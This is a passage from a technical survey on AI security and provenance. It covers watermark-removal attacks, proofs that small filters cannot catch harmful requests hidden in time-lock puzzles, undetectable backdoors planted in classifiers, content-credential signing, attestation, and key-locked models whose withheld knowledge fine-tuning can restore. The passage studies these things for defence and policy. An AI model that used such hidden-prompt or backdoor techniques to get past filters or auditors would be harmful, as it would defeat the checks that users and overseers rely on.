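Automated judges of quality were also unreliable. The best one, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, reached 77.4 per cent on a score that combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections, and such errors build up over hundreds of edits. This part of the reply is the most likely to become outdated, because GPT-4o is a model from 2024 and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attacks viable. They tested three watermarks and used ten volunteers as reviewers.

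They also doubt that small steps can connect all good answers. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good responses to a request for a story. Most versions halfway between them would be a muddle, so an attacker who insisted on quality at every step might never get from one to the other. But the attacker could tolerate a brief dip in quality or make larger changes, and needs to reach only one good story without the mark.

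*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a universal judge of quality cannot exist for program code, because it would have to decide whether any given program does what the prompt asked, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The objection is sound against the theorem as stated, but a few tests would probably be enough for someone trying to disguise a single homework exercise.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and it is unclear how hard they are to meet. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are still worth having because they catch people who simply copy and paste, and can help keep generated text out of training data and make it less convenient to cheat or mass-produce misinformation. They don't expect these watermarks to stop someone determined.

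### Filters with less computing power than the model

The filters that a provider puts around a model are usually much smaller than the model, since a large filter would add cost and delay. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting gap, in which the filter has to accept or reject a prompt quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason about it at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap makes some models impossible to protect.

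Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the classic version, the puzzle is a pair of numbers *r* and *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and the solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes must start with *r* and square repeatedly, *t* times in all, and extra machines don't help because each squaring needs the previous result. The maker knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *n* has 2,048 bits and *t* is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and the solver needs a billion.

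The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model can solve but that takes longer to solve than the filter runs. A filter that blocked these prompts would have to block innocent ones about as often.

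The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A quantum computer could break the classic version, but newer ones rely on a form of LWE, so the recent results on LWE's structured variants may be relevant. In this case, a faster algorithm would help the defender, because the filter could use it too.

The proof can be criticized for using a contrived model, one with a special mode for opening puzzles and obeying what it finds inside. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body may have to impose a filter without seeing the weights, so the filter should work for every model, and one counterexample shows that it can't. Their answer is right about guarantees but gives little indication of how often a filter on an actual product will fail. A filter that stops most dangerous requests may still be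 worth running.

Ball and colleagues extend the result by showing that if the model and the malicious user share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, as long as it cannot break the encryption. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them also fails if the hidden request can survive the rewriting. The proof for this case uses ideas from watermarking, because a code that preserves a mark through a certain class of edits can preserve a harmful instruction through the same edits.

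A separate theorem concerns filters that check a model's answers. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, but which are harmful by some measure that takes far longer to compute. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem does not apply where harm is easy to recognise, as in a plain recipe for a bomb.

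### The case for judgement inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. A filter with as much computing power as the model could fall outside their main theorem, but it would cost about as much to run, and somebody would have to make sure it was safe. If they could do that, they might as well use the filter in place of the model. Ball and colleagues therefore want developers to spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and auditors to have access to the weights.

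Other researchers have reached a similar view from practice. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that an external filter has no access to the model's internal states while it processes a prompt, and proposes using those states to detect harm.

Proving that judgement outside the model can fail does not show that judgement inside it will work. The theorems give no method for training a model to recognise harm, and no bound on how often a trained model would miss it. Ball and colleagues report that a follow-up study, inspired by their idea, also got past the safeguards inside several production models. They also say that acting on an output in the world may be the only way to judge how harmful it is, which would seem to be as much of a problem for judgement inside the model as outside it.

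The theorems about filters add little for open-weight models, since users can run the model without the filter. Experiments on fine-tuning are needed to determine whether judgement built into the weights stays there.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test reveals

Outsiders need some way to check a safeguard built into a model's weights, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this is sometimes impossible. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only somebody with a secret key can trigger. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the company can tell a customer how to alter a few insignificant digits of an application so that the model always approves it.

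In the formal version, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h̃* together with a key. For any input *x*, the key holder can compute a nearby input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer, *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier. The practical meaning of undetectability depends on whether the tester can only send inputs or can also read the weights.

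Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send it inputs. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only when the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor.

Their result for testers who can read the weights is more surprising but much narrower. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Under assumptions about lattices or about finding hidden patterns in random data, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. However, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes, the proof covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from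 a known random distribution, and modern language models are very different.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models using a powerful form of program scrambling that is still far too slow to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a practical construction for modern networks, but the backdoor's undetectability is a conjecture.

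Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a different kind of backdoor can be hidden in deep networks, even from testers with unlimited computing power. This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that the network treats as almost identical. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Every network of this kind has such pairs of inputs, but finding one is as hard as certain lattice problems. A dishonest trainer already knows one, which is why the weights reveal so little about whether the network has a backdoor.

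Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no test can flag backdoored networks more often than honest ones by a margin above √(*m*/*n*). For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, this limit is 10 percentage points. The trainer's advantage in finding close pairs grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), which here is 2^100. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key could efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key gave its owner, a weakness Christ and Gunn had pointed out to them. Bogdanov's group also suggests a benign use for its own version. A trainer could reveal the secret, or prove knowledge of it, to show who had trained the network, and anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

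### What outsiders can still do

None of this shows that any released model has a backdoor, but a clean test report cannot rule one out in general. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that this is a problem for adversarial training. Even if someone invented a method that made classifiers perfectly resistant to attack, a trainer might be able to plant an undetectable backdoor in the results. An outsider could not then tell a resistant classifier from one that could be fooled on every input. Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights, which would help with many things but might not let them tell the two apart.

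Goldwasser and colleagues considered three remedies for backdoors planted by a model's trainer. First, the trainer could prove that they trained the model correctly, but this takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. This remedy works best if the customer has specified the whole method, and much less well if they are paying for the trainer's expertise. Second, the customer could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can be made to survive that. Third, the customer could add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the trigger if they know roughly how large a change it involves, but a trainer who expects the noise can design around it.

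The later paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The idea is related to a technique for functions whose value at one point can be computed from their values at random other points. If the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, for example, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any random *r*. The user can query the model at *x* + *r* and *r*, and never has to submit the input *x* that might contain the trigger. This needs no access to the weights, but the correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to see what that structure would be when the model has to judge whether a request is dangerous.

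## Signing outputs and proving which model made them

Checking who issued a file is much easier than checking what a model's weights might do. The provider signs a statement of the file's origin, and anyone can verify the signature without access to the model. The signature doesn't prove which model ran, since that requires special hardware or a cryptographic proof of the computation.

### From a prompt to a signed picture

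Content Credentials is an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose a user asks an image service for a picture of a lighthouse. After the model generates it, the service's software saves it as a JPEG and writes a record of its origin, made up of short statements called assertions. One might state that a trained model created the picture, another might hold a thumbnail, and a third holds a hash of the file.

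Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) requires this hash in a standard record, because the hash ties the record to one particular file. The record sits inside the JPEG, and the hash it contains can't cover itself. The software therefore leaves a gap for the record, hashes everything outside the gap, and then writes the record into it.

Next, the software hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim. If *F* is the file outside the gap, and *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the assertions, one of which contains *H*(*F*), then in simplified form

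*C* = (*H*(*A*₁), …, *H*(*A*ₙ)) and σ = Sign(*k*, *C*)

where *H* is the hash function, *k* the private key, *C* the claim and σ the signature. Changing the picture changes *H*(*F*), changing an assertion changes its hash in the claim, and changing the claim invalidates σ.

A forger could still write a new record and sign it with their own key. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. Another authority may certify that one, and so on, but the chain must end at an authority the checker already trusts. C2PA publishes a list of trusted authorities, and users can add others.

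The service should also get a time stamp, because without one the record stops being valid when the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. A separate authority receives a hash of the signature, adds the date and signs both. A checker can then establish years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

To verify a picture's signed record, a program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and time stamp, and follows the chain of certificates. Under the C2PA standard, a record is *valid* if its signature is sound, and *trusted* if its signer also has a certificate from a listed authority. Someone who issued themselves a certificate in a newspaper's name could make a valid record but not a trusted one, so an app that showed the same badge for both would mislead its users.

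### A changed pixel, a missing record and a false statement

The check fails if someone changes the picture and leaves the old record in place, whether they brighten a single pixel, resave the picture at a lower quality or add a ship to the horizon. Editing software that supports the standard avoids this by writing a new record. It checks the old record, stores it with the result of that check, lists the edits and signs the new file. It may delete assertions from the old record, such as a photographer's location, but the new record must declare the deletion.

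The signed record is easier to remove than to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it. The check then gives no warning. A missing signature is not a good reason to suspect a picture, because most photographs ever taken are unsigned.

Verification doesn't catch a false statement from a trusted signer. If a company on the trust list signed the generated lighthouse as a photograph, the hashes would match and the record would count as trusted. C2PA (2025) states that credentials show only that the recorded history is well-formed and free from tampering, not that it is true. A credential can also mislead when the signer isn't lying, since a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture.

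The standard separates the signer's own assertions from those gathered elsewhere, such as text a user typed in, and holds the signer responsible only for its own. Even if the hash covers a location in a photograph's ordinary metadata, the standard doesn't attribute that location to the signer unless the software copies it into the signer's own assertions.

Once somebody discovers a false statement, the certificate authority can revoke the signer's certificate. Checkers will then reject new signatures, but they may still accept a record time-stamped before the revocation, because the certificate was valid at the time. They could stop trusting the authority itself, but they would then reject its honest customers' records too.

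### Finding a lost record

A watermark can help recover a record that someone has stripped from a picture. The service hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the record under that identifier in a database. It must add the watermark before it hashes the file, because the watermark changes the pixels. If a screenshot of the lighthouse turns up later, a detector can read the identifier and fetch the record. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls a record that people can find this way a Durable Content Credential. A fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance can serve the same purpose without altering the picture.

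The hash in the recovered record won't match the screenshot, so the signature authenticates only the original. Someone still has to compare the screenshot with the original, perhaps using the thumbnail. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the watermark onto another picture, which would then be linked to the lighthouse picture's genuine record. For this reason, C2PA doesn't allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace the hash.

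Plain text is harder to sign because it contains only characters, with no separate place for a record. Version 2.3 still defines a way to embed one, which Constable and Hadley (2026) describe and criticise in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the scheme writes each byte of the record as one invisible character. The record can then stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

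Each of these invisible characters takes up three or four bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, so a 10-kilobyte record would add nearly 40 kilobytes to an email that might otherwise have only two. Any program that filters out invisible characters deletes the record, and if someone corrects even one typo, the hash no longer matches the text.

Constable and Hadley also object that the scheme violates Unicode's rules for variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the scheme's fragility and security, and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. Structured text has tidier options. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 also lets software put the record in a comment block or a web page's code.

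A text watermark could in principle point to a stored record, but only in fairly long passages. A 64-bit identifier would take 1,024 characters at Fairoze and colleagues' most compact rate of one bit per 16 characters, and any error correction would add to that. Anthropic uses a statistical watermark for Claude's text and attaches Content Credentials only to files.

### Why the service keeps the signing key

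The weights are the wrong place for a signature, partly because the network finishes its work before the file exists. It computes probabilities or changes to pixels, and other software then writes the exact bytes that the hash depends on. The signing software may also have to retrieve credentials from online services, as C2PA's guidance notes, and a time stamp has to come from an outside authority.

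If the developer of an open-weight model supplied a signing program and a private key with the download, anyone who controlled the computer could extract the key, because the program would need it in usable form to sign anything. They could then sign a real photograph as the model's work, perhaps to discredit it, or sign a fake with whatever history they liked, so the signature would no longer be evidence of where a file came from.

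A hosted provider that suspects its signing key has leaked can revoke the certificate and install a new key on its own servers. The developer of a downloadable model could not take back a key shipped with the model. Revoking the certificate would also stop honest users from making trusted signatures, and anyone could extract the replacement key from the next release.

Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a more sensible arrangement. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines sign the output with their own certificates and manage their own watermarking keys. The signature then identifies the customer rather than Mistral, which is more accurate because Mistral doesn't control what happens on those machines.

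Keeping the signing key out of the model's weights protects the signature from forgery, but leaves the output of private copies of the model unsigned unless their users choose to sign it. Signing is therefore most useful to people who want others to believe them.

### A company's word about its model

Even when the signature is genuine, outsiders have only the service's word for which model it used. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, point out that a reseller may claim to offer a particular company's model when customers have no way of checking. A provider could also charge for its best model and quietly run a cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues call the absence of such cheating "service integrity", and part of their definition is that, for every request *x*,

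*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *M*\* is the model the customer is paying for, *S* is whatever actually answers, *D* measures how much their distributions of answers differ, and ε is a small tolerance. The bill must also match the published price.

A customer could estimate *D* by sending many test requests, but a dishonest provider might recognise the tests and use the right model only for those. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can instead provide evidence of which model produced each answer.

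### Hardware attestation

A processor that supports attestation contains a private key, and its manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. The processor runs the model in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. As the software loads, the system hashes both the code and the file of weights. The software also creates a new pair of signing keys inside the protected area, and the processor signs a report:

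*R* = Sign(*k*_chip, (*H*(code), *H*(weights), *pk*, *n*))

In this report, *pk* is the new public key and *n* is a random number that the customer chooses, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The protected software can then sign each request and answer with the new private key. The customer checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with the expected values and verifies the signature on the answer.

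With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and compute the expected hash. If the weights are secret, customers can only tell whether the provider is using the same file as before, unless an auditor they trust has examined it. The hash of the code is also of little use unless somebody has read the code, because a program could load the advertised weights and then pass difficult requests to a different model.

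Attestation doesn't change the network's arithmetic, so a larger model doesn't need a larger proof. Most of the extra work is hashing the files and encrypting data as it moves between protected processors. But customers must trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical defences. An attacker who extracted the key from one processor could sign a false report about any model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

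A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that binds it to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then prove that the committed weights, applied to the request, produced that result.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that *AB* = *C* for three matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

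*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If *n* is 4,096, multiplying *A* and *B* the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is negligible for a large prime.

Freivalds's test requires the checker to see the matrices. Proof systems for neural networks combine similar shortcuts with cryptographic commitments, so the checker can confirm that the equations hold without seeing the weights. These systems usually have to replace the model's decimal numbers with whole numbers and handle functions such as exponentials separately. The proof therefore applies to the converted model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

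A proof that a particular model produced an output must also cover the random numbers used to pick each token. If the provider could choose these numbers freely, it could generate a hundred answers, pick the one it preferred, and still give a valid proof that the model had produced it. One remedy is to compute the random numbers from the customer's request and a key the provider has already committed to.

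Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. A conventional model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or 3.5 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens. The checker can skip most of this work, but the prover has to do all of it and then carry out cryptographic operations on the results. Ko and Kim's proof for watermarked images avoids this overhead because it covers none of the network's own arithmetic.

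This makes zero-knowledge proofs better suited to occasional disputes or audits than to every chat message. A provider that had committed to its weights and kept the request, the answer and the random numbers could produce the proof later if a court asked for it.

Both methods also require the suspected party to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model has no reason to offer them. Customers might still learn something from a refusal if honest competitors routinely offered such proofs.

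### Replacing the signature algorithms

Signed records, attestation reports and certificates are only as secure as the signature algorithms behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in algorithms they did not name. The weaknesses have always existed, and the companies' researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies also withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

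The post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are unaffected and rely on different mathematics. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies joined, backs the US government's call for everyone to move as soon as possible.

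No public information shows whether the weaknesses affect signed media. Version 2.3 of Content Credentials allows three kinds of signature, ECDSA, RSA-PSS and Ed25519, none of which is in the post-quantum standards. C2PA forbids any algorithm that its specification doesn't list, so a company can't switch to a new one on its own.

C2PA would first have to add a replacement signature algorithm to the list. Certificate authorities would then need to issue certificates for the new keys, and time-stamping authorities would need new keys too. Checking programs would need updates before signers switched, or they would reject the new records. A record's claim can carry only one signature, so signers couldn't include both an old and a new one during the transition.

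Files that people have already signed are a harder problem. C2PA's specification provides for a list of deprecated algorithms, which checkers still accept but signers may no longer use. This works well if an algorithm is weakening slowly, but if forgery became practical, an attacker could sign a new fake with a deprecated algorithm and checkers would accept it. Removing the algorithm completely would prevent this, but every genuine file signed with it would also fail the check.

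A time stamp can show that a signature existed before forgery became possible, as long as the time stamp itself doesn't rely on a broken algorithm. An archive could protect its older files by adding what C2PA calls an update manifest, a new record that refers to the old one by its hash and leaves the picture unchanged. The archive would need to sign and time-stamp this record with a new algorithm while the old signatures were still reliable.

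New algorithms can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) therefore treats the ability to swap algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

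The newer signatures are also much longer. An Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes up 2,420. A picture can hold that much, and C2PA already suggests setting aside 25 kilobytes for the signature and its accompanying data when the final size is unknown. The extra length would be a serious problem for signatures hidden in the wording of a text. Fairoze and colleagues needed about 1,000 tokens to hide 328 bits, so at the same rate an ML-DSA signature would need about 59,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

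## Encrypting a model or locking it to a key

Researchers have tried five techniques for controlling access to a model, its knowledge or its users' prompts. A signature on a picture, by contrast, does not control who can run the model that made it. The five techniques scramble different things and give the key to different people, though people sometimes call them all encryption.

| Technique | Who holds the key | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
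|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | Whoever runs the model | Theft of the file from a disk or backup | Theft while the model is running |
| Protected hardware | The processors | Snooping by the machine's operator | Flaws in the chips |
| Key-dependent network | Licensed customers | Unlicensed use of a copied file | Sharing of the key by a customer |
| Credential-locked knowledge | Approved users | Ordinary requests for restricted knowledge | Recovery of the knowledge from the weights |
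| Homomorphic encryption | The user | Reading of prompts and answers by the provider | Theft of the provider's weights |

None of them stops a person with a valid key from misusing the model.

### Encrypted files and protected hardware

The simplest technique is to encrypt the stored wethe file of weights, for example with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), so that a thief who copies it gets random-looking bytes. But as *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) points out, rightful users have to decrypt the model before they can use it, and a thief can steal it at that point. The network computes with the actual weights, so a readable copy has to exist somewhere while the model runs.

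Protected hardware keeps that copy in memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system in which the main processor encrypts the model's working memory with keys that the operator never has. The hardware also encrypts data sent to and between the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The GPUs release their session keys only after hardware attestation confirms what the machine is running. A developer could therefore rent computers from a cloud company without letting that company read the weights or the users' prompts.

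This protection can now run with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off, and found that a well-configured system generated text 1 to 3 per cent more slowly with it on. Poorly configured systems lost 30 to 40 per cent of their speed, largely because every instruction to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower with protection on.

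Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so it helps that Chrapek and Copik (2025), at ETH Zurich, reported a similarly modest loss of 4 to 8 per cent on older GPUs in *Confidential LLM Inference*. But Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and their measurements do not show whether it would withstand an attack.

### From NN-Lock to EGAN

A company that sells a model for use on customers' own devices risks having it copied. It could add a program that checks for a licence key, but a pirate could bypass that program and run the model as usual. Researchers have therefore tried to make the network itself depend on the key.

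Alam, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *NN-Lock*, extended a scheme that Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020) had published in *Deep-Lock*. In the earlier scheme, a master key generates a separate key *k*ᵢ for each weight *w*ᵢ, and the locked weight is

*w*′ᵢ = *S*[*w*ᵢ ⊕ *k*ᵢ]

Here ⊕ flips the bits of the weight where the key has a 1, and *S* is a substitution table from AES. The software reverses this operation for every query, so it doesn't keep an unlocked copy of the model in memory.

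Alam and colleagues tested the scheme on three image classifiers with between 86,000 and 1.25 million weights. With the right key, the classifiers were exactly as accurate as before. With 100 random wrong keys, their average accuracy was about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten categories. Retraining the locked models on a tenth of the original data didn't help, but this is weak evidence of security, because scrambled weights are a poor starting point for training and an attacker with that much data could train a new small classifier instead. The scheme also performs only one substitution, while AES repeats substitution and mixing over at least ten rounds. Alam and colleagues didn't try to work out the key in their experiments.

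Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EGAN*, applied the idea to three generative adversarial networks. DCGAN makes pictures from random numbers, CycleGAN turns labelled maps of street scenes into photographs, and SRGAN enlarges small photographs. The key is a secret change to the input:

*x*\* = *x* + *c*(1 − *b*)

where *x* is the input and *b* is a secret list of ones and zeros. Wherever *b* has a zero, the user's software adds a constant *c*, which was 10 in the experiments. For DCGAN, the key changes 256 numbers out of 8,192 or 32,768, depending on the size of the picture. Changing just one gave no protection, and changing 4,096 ruined the pictures even for people with the key.

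During training, the network learns to produce realistic pictures from the changed inputs. The training objective also rewards it for processing unchanged inputs differently, as measured by

*D* = ‖*G*ₗ(*x*) − *G*ₗ(*x*\*)‖²

where *G*ₗ stands for the values in one of the network's later layers. A larger *D* means that an input without the key leads to more distorted values there, and so to a worse picture.

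The table gives one result for each network. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better. For the other two measures, a higher score is better.

| Network and measure | Unprotected | With key | Without key | Without key, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, bird pictures (FID) | 58.34 | 47.68 | 96.26 | 271.87 |
| CycleGAN, share of pixels matching the map | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
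| SRGAN, standard test photographs (decibels) | 29.38 | 29.08 | 25.14 | 19.42 |

People with the key lost little or no quality. Zhu and colleagues call the output without the key unusable, which is reasonable for DCGAN but not for all three networks. Without the key, SRGAN lost about 4 decibels, which means the average squared error was about two and a half times as large. Its enlarged photographs were worse but hardly noise. That loss of quality might put off a paying customer, but it would be less reassuring to someone worried about faked photographs, since a slightly blurry fake can still deceive people.

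When Zhu and colleagues left the reward for distortion out of training, fine-tuning restored almost all the quality without the key, with an FID of 53.54 for DCGAN and 29.10 decibels for SRGAN. With the reward, fine-tuning made both networks' output much worse than before, though CycleGAN recovered partway, to 0.51. This shows that one kind of fine-tuning failed, but a real attacker who saw the pictures getting worse would try something else.

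The experiments also assume that an attacker without the key will supply only ordinary inputs. There are about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 256 positions out of 8,192, which rules out guessing, but someone with the weights can study how the network responds to different changes. SRGAN's key is much weaker because it changes whole colour channels, and a colour picture has only three, so there are seven ways to choose which ones to change.

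*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses some of a model's most influential weights as the key. The method is meant to complement protected hardware, which would guard the model while it runs. If the model file leaked, it would be less useful without those weights. However, the paper's security analysis leaves out attackers who know the rule for choosing them.

Most of this research tests old or small image networks, and the people who designed the locks ran the tests. They wanted to protect an owner's investment, so they measured how much quality a pirate loses. They did not test whether a pirate could still do harm with the degraded model.

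### Knowledge behind a password

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to lock only part of what a language model knows, so that it would answer medical questions for doctors and refuse them for everyone else. The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message.

They trained the model on pairs of answers. If the key λ is present, the preferred answer *y*₁ to a medical question *x* is a detailed reply and the rejected answer *y*₂ is a refusal. Without the key, the preference is reversed. For questions with the key, training minimises

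−log σ( β log [*f*(*y*₁ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₁ | λ, *x*)] − β log [*f*(*y*₂ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₂ | λ, *x*)] )

where *f* is the probability that the model gives an answer, *f*₀ is the same probability before this training, β is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The value falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The three Llama models that Liu and colleagues trained answered or refused as intended in at least 99.7 per cent of the medical tests. In a second task, which restricted facts about invented authors, they did so in 95 to 98 per cent. Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys, so guessing was unlikely to work anyway.

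The more serious problem is that SudoLM's medical knowledge is still in the weights, unencrypted, and the model has only learned when to withhold it. An encrypted file is useless without the key, but someone who can fine-tune SudoLM can train it to stop withholding the knowledge. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that other researchers did this to similar password-locked models in 2024, using a small number of examples and no password.

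This kind of password makes more sense on a hosted service, where users can't change the weights. Even there, SudoLM has one fixed key for everybody, so if one doctor posts it online, all users can unlock the model until the provider blocks that key or trains in a new one. Later work has moved towards company use. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains one model to answer according to an employee's role, though *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticises it for relying on small, simplified datasets. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) also scrambles a model's internal values, but describes the result as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content" and assumes that attackers don't control a secret on the server.

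### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed a lock for open-weight models. The key is a list of parts of the network to swap between layers, affecting about 5 per cent of the weights. Anyone can run the model as published, while people with the key can rearrange it into one with extra abilities.

This only works if the developer trains the model for it from the start, because rearranging an ordinary network destroys what it has learned. El Feghali and colleagues first trained both the public and the keyed arrangements on public text, so that the public one learned to rely less on the movable weights. They then trained those weights on private data through the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's behaviour. The extra training can be as little as about 5 per cent of normal training.

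In one test, a model with 180 million weights learned 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half the biographies, and it recalled none of the other half, just like a model that had never seen them. An attacker with part of the key gained almost nothing unless they had more than 90 per cent of it.

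These results are better than those for passwords in prompts, but invented facts are easy to protect because nobody can work out a fictional person's salary from another person's biography. An attacker might restore a general skill, such as chemistry, by training the model on textbooks. The largest model tested had 650 million weights, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof of security. They also found that the locked weights leave a statistical trace, which could help someone search for the key. Anyone with the key can apply it, save the rearranged weights and share them as an ordinary file.

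Developers can also keep restricted knowledge in separate add-on weights and give these only to approved users. The public file then doesn't contain that knowledge, which is a stronger guarantee than a learned refusal. El Feghali and colleagues object that the add-ons are bulky and that withholding weights defeats the purpose of open release. For a model with 100 billion weights, they estimate 1.9 gigabytes for an add-on and about 266 kilobytes for their key. The developer could encrypt the add-on, publish it and keep only the small decryption key private, though the download would be larger.

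### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key, the server runs the model on the encrypted version, and the user decrypts the answer. The scheme most of these systems use, called CKKS, has operations ⊕ and ⊗ for which

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* + *b* and Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* · *b*

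where Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the rest. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before the server must refresh it, and this step, called bootstrapping, is slow.

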